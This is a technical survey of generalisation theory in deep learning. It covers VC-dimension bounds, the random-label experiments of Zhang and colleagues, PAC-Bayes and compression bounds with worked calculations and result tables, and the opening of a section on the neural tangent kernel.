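# Five theories of generalisation in deep learning compared: PAC-Bayes, the neural tangent kernel, mean-field theory, double descent and Entropy-SGD

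## What a theory of generalisation has to explain

Generalisation, in machine learning, is accurate prediction on data that a model did not see during training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for weights that give the right answers on a fixed set of examples. Right answers on those examples are little evidence of generalisation, since a lookup table could give them too. Yet large networks often predict well on new inputs even when they have far more weights than training examples, and researchers still disagree about why. Five bodies of work are relevant to this question: PAC-Bayes bounds, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), mean-field theory, double descent and Entropy-SGD.

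### Errors, weights and exact fits

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error, or risk, is the probability that it misclassifies a new example. Theorists usually assume that training and new examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. That distribution is unknown, so experimenters can't compute the true error and instead estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples they held back from training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A small gap alone doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, because one that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and new data, which gives a gap close to zero.

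Practitioners train most networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. Each step takes a small random batch of examples, computes how the loss (a numerical penalty for wrong predictions) changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A model is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit the training data exactly. A model interpolates when it does fit the data exactly, including any wrongly labelled examples.

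Weights that fit the training data equally well can give different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ and so fit perfectly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−5, 5). On the new input (2, 1), these three pairs predict 4, 10 and −5. All three have zero training error, so training error gives no reason to prefer one. Gradient descent started at (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), because each update adds a multiple of the training input to the weights, and (1, 2) is the only multiple of that input that fits. This pair is called the minimum-norm solution because it has the smallest length of any exact fit, $\sqrt{5}$ compared with 5 for (5, 0).

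*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the general version for linear models. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs, let $y$ hold the targets, and let there be at least $n$ weights. SGD starting from zero always produces weights of the form $w = X^\top\alpha$, a combination of the inputs. An exact fit requires $Xw = y$. Substituting for $w$ gives $XX^\top\alpha = y$, which has a single solution when the inputs are linearly independent. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains only inner products between pairs of examples, so we can replace them with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. This gives kernel regression, which comes up again with the NTK.

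Zhang and colleagues solved such a system on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% without adding anything to prevent overfitting. A small norm does not fully explain this low error. Applying a wavelet transform to the images beforehand halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

### Capacity and uniform convergence

Statisticians had good reason to expect trouble from so many weights. For one function fixed in advance, the error on a large sample lies close to the true error, for the same reason that an opinion poll works. Training, however, selects a function after the sample is in hand, and among very many candidates some will fit by luck. Uniform convergence removes the problem by requiring the two errors to be close for every function in the class $\mathcal{H}$ at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over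 the draw of the sample,

$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \text{true error}(h) - \text{training error}(h) \right| \le \epsilon .$$

When this holds, the guarantee applies to whichever function the training procedure returns. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) calls such guarantees "what you see is what you get" bounds. Their $\epsilon$ is typically of order $\sqrt{\text{capacity}/n}$, up to logarithmic terms.

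Capacity measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. The best-known measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. A straight line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. Rademacher complexity is calculated for the actual inputs. Each input is given a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and the complexity is how closely the best-fitting function in the class agrees with those labels, averaged over many rounds of tosses. A rigid class scores near 0 and a class that can match any tosses scores 1. Neither quantity depends on the true labels.

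A hypothesis class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee is stronger when the dimension is smaller. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress that VC dimension is a property of the class as a whole, not a measure of any member's simplicity. It also differs from the number of parameters, since the class of sine curves $\sin \alpha x$ has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

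For neural networks, though, capacity does grow with size. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With $W$ weights in $L$ layers, the VC dimension is at most of the order of $WL\log W$, and some networks come close to this upper bound. For a network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, the ratio under the square root would be 33 even if the VC dimension only equalled the number of weights. The bound on the gap would then be about 5.7, before any constant. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous.

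The theory's practical advice was to choose a model large enough to capture the pattern but too small to fit the noise, or to restrain a larger model with explicit regularisation. Common regularisers are weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and data augmentation, which adds cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images. The theory could still be reconciled with the success of large networks if SGD reached only a small, well-behaved part of what a network can express, so that the network's effective capacity was low. In that case, training should fail when the labels contain no pattern.

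### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them without changing the optimiser's settings. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "airplane". Because the labels are unrelated to the images, no method can beat chance on the test set. Networks of low effective capacity would have had a high training error, but these networks did not.

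They used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained reduced versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks) with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. On ImageNet they trained the full Inception V3. In some runs they replaced all the labels. In others they replaced only a fraction of the labels, shuffled the pixels of every image with the same permutation, shuffled each image's pixels with its own permutation, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below come from runs without explicit regularisation.

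| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks also fitted the scrambled images and the pure noise. On ImageNet, Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about chance level. The table also shows that the small Inception and the three-layer perceptron, which have similar numbers of weights, both fit the training set perfectly on true labels. Their test accuracies still differ by 33 percentage points, so neither the training error nor the number of weights explains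 the difference.

Random labels slowed training only by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the factor at 1.5 to 3.5. The loss took longer to start falling, then fell fast. It started falling sooner on noise images than on natural images with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart and are therefore easier to label arbitrarily. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks learned whatever signal was left and memorised the rest. They still fitted the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of corrupted labels grew.

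Explicit regularisation mattered less than the classical picture would suggest. Without data augmentation and weight decay, the small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing regularisation lowered accuracy much more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, and data augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. Inception V3 with dropout and weight decay still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Their results support that conclusion, but they do not show that regularisation is unimportant, since ImageNet accuracy fell by eighteen points without it.

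A short theorem accompanying the experiments shows that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any chosen outputs on $n$ inputs of dimension $d$. For the 50,000 cropped CIFAR-10 training images, with 2,352 pixel values each, this is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table have. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments SGD also found such weights.

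### What the experiment refutes and what it leaves standing

The small Inception has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points when trained on true labels and about 90 when trained on random labels. Both runs use the same architecture, images, number of examples and optimiser. A bound on the gap that depends only on these has the same value for both runs, and it must be at least about 0.9 to hold for the second, so it cannot explain the gap of 0.14 in the first. This rules out the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class as explanations, as well as uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's result can change in the worst case when one example is replaced. It also rules out low effective capacity, at least as a property of the architecture and optimiser alone, because SGD can fit random labels.

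The theorems of classical learning theory still hold, but they do not show that a deep network generalises because its hypothesis class is simple, and that explanation fails. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, finite capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution of data, but a model without such a guarantee may still do well on the distributions it is used on in practice.

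Random labels also do not fully exclude, at least in principle, bounds that use the labels, such as margin bounds, which depend on how far the training examples lie from the boundary between classes. Belkin accepts this but rejects these bounds because kernel machines that fit noisy data exactly still predict well. Suppose labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs with probability $q$. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least $q$, however much data it gets, so no valid bound on its gap can shrink to zero. This argument is strongest when $q$ is large and excludes very little on clean data, where $q$ is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter later found data distributions on which even the tightest two-sided uniform-convergence bounds stay loose for networks trained by SGD.

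Fitting the training data exactly does not guarantee good generalisation either. Belkin notes that some models provably do better with regularisation than with an exact fit, and that practitioners often stop training early. Networks trained on random labels also do more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage taught them something about the images. This sometimes helped the later training, and sometimes hurt it because the later layers had become too specialised.

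The LessWrong essay concedes that its title exaggerates and that the experiment did not affect every theoretical approach. But after the experiment, researchers could no longer attribute generalisation to a small class of functions. They had to ask why training on real data finds an exact fit that generalises when so many other exact fits do not. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory answer.

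### The phenomena that serve as tests

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, say a theory's predicted error should follow the true error when the dataset, sample size, architecture or optimiser changes. The theory should also predict an error close to the true one, take little compute and be rigorous. The VC bound is rigorous, but it has the same value for every dataset and rises with the number of weights, whereas measured error usually falls or stays level as weights are added. Eight phenomena serve as tests for the theories that follow.

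- Networks can fit real and random labels alike, but they generalise only from the real ones. Some quantity in the theory has to depend on the labels.
- Larger networks often generalise better than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones already fit the training data.
- Test error can peak near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, and then fall again as the model grows. This is the double-descent curve.
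- Error varies with the dataset and the number of examples. A given network typically errs more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and more again when some labels are corrupted. More data should lower the predicted error, yet *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports bounds that rise with the size of the training set when the batches are small.
- A trained network can need fewer examples than the kernel predictor built from its own gradients at the start of training. The size of this advantage, and the tasks on which it appears, bear directly on the NTK.
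- The choice of optimiser, batch size and learning rate can change the test error while the architecture and data stay fixed.
- In delayed generalisation, often called grokking, a network fits its training data early and its test accuracy rises only after many further updates.
- Test error often falls as a power of the number of examples $m$, roughly as $m^{-\alpha}$. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the exponent depends mainly on the data and only weakly on the architecture. The VC bound for exact fits falls as $1/m$ whatever the data, and measured exponents are often well below 1.

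### Five bodies of work of different kinds

The five theories do not all answer the same question, so they should not be scored on these tests as rivals. PAC-Bayes is a method for proving upper bounds on error. It compares a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data with one chosen afterwards, and the bound loosens as the two differ more. A PAC-Bayes bound whose assumptions hold is valid even when it is vacuous, so it should be judged on how tight it is and whether it rises and falls with the measured error.

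The NTK and mean-field theory both describe a network in the limit of infinite width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between them to the scale of the output layer. In the NTK limit, the output weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, and the network's internal representations barely change during training, so it behaves as a kernel method. In the mean-field limit, the output weights shrink as one over the width, and the representations change during training. Both limits are mathematically sound, but researchers dispute which one real networks of finite width resemble. Both describe how training proceeds rather than bounding test error, so predictions about new data need further assumptions about the task.

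Double descent is an observed curve of test error, and a set of linear and kernel models simple enough for researchers to calculate that curve. The observation can be sound even if every proposed cause is in doubt. Entropy-SGD is a training algorithm based on the hypothesis that weights in wide regions of low loss generalise better than weights in narrow ones. The algorithm could improve test accuracy for some other reason, and the hypothesis could be right even if the algorithm did not help.

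Several of these accounts can therefore be true of the same model. The NTK describes a linearised network, which can also show double descent as its size grows, and a PAC-Bayes bound can apply to its weights. The theories conflict only over causes, such as whether a network predicts well because its architecture supplies a good kernel from the start or because training gives it better features.

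## PAC-Bayes: bounding test error through a distribution over weights

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the average error of a randomised classifier, which draws new weights from a distribution for each prediction. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability over the draw of the training sample, the true error is close to the training error. The method uses two distributions, called the prior and the posterior by analogy with Bayesian statistics, although neither has to come from Bayes' rule.

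### The theorem

The prior $P$ is a distribution over weights that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The posterior $Q$ may depend on the data in any way, and in practice it is usually a cloud of weights around the trained ones. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, credits the first bounds of this kind to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and to McAllester. Langford and Seeger gave the following version in 2001. For a sample of $m$ independent examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

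$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat e(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

- $\hat e(Q)$ is the training error and $e(Q)$ the true error, both averaged over weights drawn from $Q$.
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(Q(w)/P(w)\big)$ over weights $w$ drawn from $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as $Q$ puts its mass where $P$ has little.
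- On the left, KL compares two error rates as if they were the biases of two coins: $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$.
- $\delta$ is the probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

The inequality limits how far apart the two error rates can be. To bound the true error, one computes the right-hand side, $c$, and searches numerically for the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat e(Q)\|p) \le c$. A cruder bound, $e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{c/2}$, follows from $2(q-p)^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$.

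Suppose that $m = 55{,}000$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = 5{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the training error is 3%. Then $\log(m/\delta) \approx 13.9$ and $c = 5{,}013.9/54{,}999 \approx 0.091$. The divergence from 0.03 is 0.089 at $p = 0.16$, just under $c$, and 0.099 at $p = 0.17$, so the true error is at most about 16%. The square-root formula gives $0.03 + 0.21$, or about 24%. The two bounds differ most when the training error is near zero, where the divergence bound grows in proportion to $c$ and the square-root bound in proportion to $\sqrt{c}$.

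Almost all of $c$ comes from the ratio of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ to the number of examples. With a tenth of the data and the same KL term, the exact bound would rise to about 66%. Greater confidence loosens the bound much less, since cutting $\delta$ to one in a million only raises the logarithm from 13.9 to 24.7.

### The change-of-measure proof

The usual argument requires a function fixed before the sample is drawn, so it applies to $P$ but not to $Q$, which depends on the sample. The proof therefore establishes the result for $P$ and then extends it to $Q$. An upper bound on the true error can fail only when the training error is too low, so the sketch sets the divergence to zero whenever the training error is at or above the true error.

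A fixed setting of the weights, $w$, has training error $\hat e_w$ on $m$ examples and true error $e_w$. Chernoff's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent trials, implies that $\mathrm{KL}(\hat e_w\|e_w)$ exceeds $x$ with probability at most $e^{-mx}$. Integrating over $x$ shows that the average of $e^{(m-1)\mathrm{KL}(\hat e_w\|e_w)}$ over training sets is at most $m$.

This holds for every fixed $w$, so it also holds on average over weights drawn from $P$. Because $P$ does not depend on the sample, we can swap the order of the two averages. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most $m$ exceeds $m/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then,

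$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{(m-1)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat e_w\|e_w)}\right] \le \frac{m}{\delta}.$$

The change of measure comes next. Donsker and Varadhan's formula states that for any function $h$ of the weights and any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[h(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{h(w)}\right].$$

Setting $h(w) = (m-1)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat e_w\|e_w)$ makes the last term at most $\log(m/\delta)$. Dividing by $m-1$ bounds the average divergence under $Q$. The divergence is convex, so the divergence between the average errors is no larger than the average divergence, and the theorem follows. Alquier proves a simpler bound in much the same way, using Hoeffding's inequality instead of Chernoff's.

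### Why the bound can succeed where uniform convergence fails

Uniform convergence needs a single margin that covers every function in the class, including networks that fit random labels. The PAC-Bayes theorem also holds for every posterior $Q$ at once, but its margin grows with $Q$'s distance from the prior, so networks that generalise badly do not weaken the guarantee for the rest.

The simplest case is a finite set of $M$ networks. If $Q$ puts all its mass on one network $h$, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \log(1/P(h))$. A uniform prior makes this $\log M, the same term that uniform convergence gives for a finite class. Alquier applies such a prior to a network that takes 100 × 100-pixel images and has 100 hidden units, with every weight either +1 or −1. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks, so with 10,000 training examples the bound is far above 1. But if the prior gives a network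 a probability of one in a million, its KL term is only 13.8, however many other networks there are.

Real-valued weights need a further step. Any exact setting of such weights has prior probability zero and an infinite KL term, so $Q$ has to be spread over a region. Let the prior for a weight be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the posterior be Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and a mean at distance $\mu$ from the prior's. The weight then contributes

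$$\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\left(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 + \log\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)$$

to the KL term, and contributions add up across independent weights. A weight that must be accurate to a tenth of $\sigma$ contributes at least 1.8. A weight that can vary as freely as it does under the prior contributes nothing, so a million such weights would not loosen the bound at all. What the bound measures is how precisely the data have to fix the weights, and this can be small even when the number of weights is very large.

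### Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bounds

Langford and Caruana computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units and several hundred training examples. They tested each trained weight separately to find how far it could move before the training error rose by about 1%. They scaled these distances by a common factor and used them as the standard deviations of a Gaussian $Q$. The procedure fails in large networks because most individual weights have almost no effect on the error, so testing them one by one does not show which ones matter.

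In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used gradient descent to choose the spreads of the weight distribution. They used a two-class version of MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9, with 55,000 training images.

1. They trained fully connected ReLU networks by SGD until the training error was almost zero.
2. They centred a Gaussian $Q$ on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, which do not depend on the data, and gave it one variance for all weights.
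3. They minimised the square-root form of the bound by gradient descent, adjusting the centre of $Q$, its variances and the prior's variance together. A smooth loss stood in for the error rate, which has no useful gradient.
4. They drew 150,000 networks from the final $Q$ to estimate its training error, and computed the bound by exact inversion. Allowing for failures in both the theorem and the estimate, each bound holds with probability 96.5%.

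| Hidden layers × units | Weights | SGD network: test error | Random network: test error | KL term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
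| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The bounds on test error range from 16% to 22%, which is loose compared with the limit of about 3% from held-out data. But as far as Dziugaite and Roy knew, no earlier explicit bound for trained networks with more weights than examples had been below 100%. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million, at least hundreds of times the number of training images. In the smallest single-layer network, the KL term averages about 0.011 per weight, so the data hardly constrain most of the weights.

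Unlike any capacity measure of the whole hypothesis class, the KL term depends on the labels. With the same architecture, it is about 39 times larger on random labels than on true ones. In the random-label run, setting $Q$ equal to $P$ would have given a training error near 50%, a KL term of zero and a valid bound just above 50%, but gradient descent stopped at a training error of 11% with a very large KL term. The optimisation was therefore imperfect, and the reported bounds on true labels may also be well above the best ones available.

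The bound rises from 17.0% to 22.3% as the two-layer network grows from 300 to 1,200 units per layer, while the measured test error stays at 1.5%. The rise is modest for a sevenfold increase in weights, but the bound does not explain why larger networks often do better.

Dziugaite and Roy started from the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only when a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. For networks trained on true labels, the original SGD weights stayed well inside the optimised distribution, which supports the idea that such a volume exists around them. It does not show that SGD preferentially finds such regions, or that their volume causes the low test error. Entropy-SGD uses local entropy, a closely related measure of volume, as a training objective.

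### Short descriptions and small KL terms

A second way to get a small KL term is to compress the trained network. Let $|h|$ be the number of bits needed to write down network $h$ in a code chosen before seeing the data. A prior proportional to $2^{-|h|}$ gives higher probability to networks with shorter descriptions. If $Q$ puts all its mass on one compressed network, the KL term is at most about $|h|\log 2$, plus a small correction for encoding the length itself. A network compressed to one kilobyte (8,192 bits) therefore has a KL term of at most about 5,700, plus that correction, however many weights it had originally.

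In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues applied this idea with standard compression tools. They pruned the network by setting many weights to zero, then rounded the remaining weights to a small set of shared values. Small random changes to these weights barely affect the predictions, so encoding the weights exactly uses more bits than necessary. They saved some of these bits by adding Gaussian noise to the non-zero weights and bounding the error of the noisy network.

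On MNIST, pruning removed 98.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights. Its effective size came to 6.23 kilobytes and the bound on its error to 46%. On ImageNet, compression reduced MobileNet, an architecture designed for phones, from 5.93 megabytes to an effective 350 kilobytes. The bound on its error was 96.5%, or 89% when a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. The 96.5% bound is lower than the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes, but far above the pruned network's measured error of about 40% on the validation images.

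Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks during training instead of afterwards. They wrote the weights as $\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$, where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix (not the prior) and $w$ is a much shorter vector. They trained only $w$, rounded its entries to a few learned values and stored the result with a variable-length code. The matrix and the starting point come from a random seed fixed in advance, so only $w$, the list of rounded values and a few settings count towards the description length. The best MNIST network compressed to 0.38 kilobytes and the best ImageNet network to 46.3 kilobytes.

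| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, prior independent of the data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.6% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the third column remain well above the test errors of ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception that Zhang and colleagues trained without regularisation had a test error of about 14%, while the bound here is 58.2%. Part of the difference comes from the compression. The best CIFAR-10 network can be described in 1.2 kilobytes, and its bound implies that it misclassifies roughly a third of its training images. The noisy ImageNet network of Zhou and colleagues misclassified 35% of its training images. These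 bounds therefore apply to networks that do not fit the training data exactly, and do little to explain directly how networks that do can generalise.

Compression accounts for the difference between real and random labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. In every case they could remove half the weights without losing training accuracy, but beyond that, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random. Lotfi and colleagues add that there are far fewer short descriptions than possible labellings, so almost no random labelling can be compressed much. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take up about 20 kilobytes, and a network that reproduces them all must contain that information. Its KL term is then at least about $\log 10$ per image, which for a perfect fit gives a bound of $1 - 1/10$, or 90%. This is the error of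 random guessing, so the theorem is consistent with the random-label experiment.

The bounds of Lotfi and colleagues also depend on structure in the images. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compresses better than a fully connected one with the same number of weights and gets a tighter bound. Shuffling the pixels removes this advantage. The tightest bounds come from small networks, even though larger ones tend to predict better. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest that better compression schemes might give larger networks the tighter bounds.

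### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem makes the usual assumption that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. A bound computed on one hospital's scans therefore may not hold for another hospital's. Successive words in a text are not independent, so bounds for language models require a careful definition of an example. Basic versions of the theorem also require the loss to have an upper limit. The error rate has one, but the logarithmic loss used to train most networks does not. Alquier describes extensions that relax both assumptions, though the resulting bounds are more complicated or looser.

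If the prior depends on the data, the bound must include a correction. A small correction is enough if we list the candidate priors in advance and choose among them afterwards. Choosing among $N$ candidates adds $\log N$ to the KL term, which is only 6.9 for a thousand candidates. Dziugaite and Roy chose the prior's variance in a similar way, from an infinite grid with a slightly larger correction for smaller variances.

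Another correction is to split the data, train the prior on one part and compute the bound on the other. This produced the much lower figures in the last column of the table. Lotfi and colleagues rightly object that these figures, though valid, explain little. If the first part of the data already yields a good network, $Q$ hardly needs to differ from the prior, so the KL term falls almost to zero, leaving an ordinary test on held-out examples. The bound still certifies that the network is accurate, but it doesn't explain why training made it accurate.

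### From a random or compressed network to the deployed one

In practice, people deploy one network with fixed, full-precision weights. Dziugaite and Roy's bound instead applies to the average error of networks drawn from $Q$, and the compression bounds apply to a smaller network that makes different mistakes. The network at the centre of $Q$ could have a high error even when the average is low, although the measured test errors in the first table show that the SGD networks did better than those drawn from $Q$.

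Two results extend the bound beyond the average error over $Q$, but neither applies to the weights that SGD originally found. A version of the theorem in Alquier covers a single random draw from $Q$, so one can draw the weights once and keep them fixed. With two classes, a majority vote over networks drawn from $Q$ has at most twice their average error, because the vote is wrong only where at least half the networks are wrong. This would give a bound of 32% for the first network in the table.

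*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) claims to bound the test error of the trained network itself, without random weights or compression. Its method, which is not PAC-Bayes, divides the space of examples into regions and adds to the training error an allowance computed from the number of examples in each region. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights, including a bound of 0.3 for a large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2.

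This claim has a serious problem. In the version that Than and Phan compute, the allowance does not depend on the network, yet the theorem explicitly covers networks trained on the same examples. A lookup table that stores every training image and mislabels all others has a training error of 0 and a true error close to 1, but it would get the same allowance as the transformer, at most 0.3. Inception V3 raises the same problem when trained on random ImageNet labels, because its training error is low and its test error is at chance level. Unless some further condition excludes such models, the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The objection would not apply to examples kept out of training, but an ordinary held-out test already gives a simple and valid bound for those.

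Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, address another weakness. The KL term compares weights, although only the network's predictions matter. A ReLU unit computes $w_2\max(w_1x, 0)$ from its input $x$, so multiplying $w_1$ by ten and dividing $w_2$ by ten leaves the output unchanged for every $x$. Yet if the prior is centred on zero with variance 1, moving the posterior's centre from (2, 3) to (20, 0.3) raises the squared-distance part of the KL term from 6.5 to about 200. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore have very different bounds.

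To fix this, Rouchouse and colleagues search over all such rescalings of the hidden units for the one with the smallest KL term. They can choose the rescaling after seeing the data without breaking the rule about priors, because they first prove the bound for a representation of the network that is the same for all rescaled versions. The KL term in that representation is never larger than the one computed from any rescaled weights, so every rescaling gives a valid bound. The smallest KL term in this representation is hard to compute, but they give an algorithm that finds the best fixed rescaling of the weights.

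In experiments with fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the search typically reduced the KL term to about a quarter of its size and the bound to about half. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. The improvement requires no change to the network's predictions, so part of the looseness of earlier bounds came from the choice of coordinates rather than the network. The guarantee still applies to networks with randomly drawn weights.

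## The neural tangent kernel: very wide networks as kernel regression

PAC-Bayes bounds limit a network's error after training, but they don't predict which exact fit training will reach. For extremely wide networks, this fit can be predicted using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. As the layers widen, training by gradient descent comes ever closer to kernel regression with the NTK as the measure of similarity. Two inputs are similar under the NTK if small changes to the weights affect the network's outputs on both in the same way.

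### From moving weights to moving outputs

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output on an input $x$, where $\theta$ contains all the weights and $\theta_0$ their random starting values. Expanding the output to first order in the weights gives

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of $x$, because the gradient is a complicated function of $x$.

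Now suppose that training minimises the squared loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ over $n$ examples. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta).$$

By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate $\nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Substituting for $d\theta/dt$ gives

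$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta).$$

The function $K$ is the NTK. If the output on $x_i$ is too low, training raises the output on $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x_i)$, so a training example most affects the inputs that are similar to it under the kernel.

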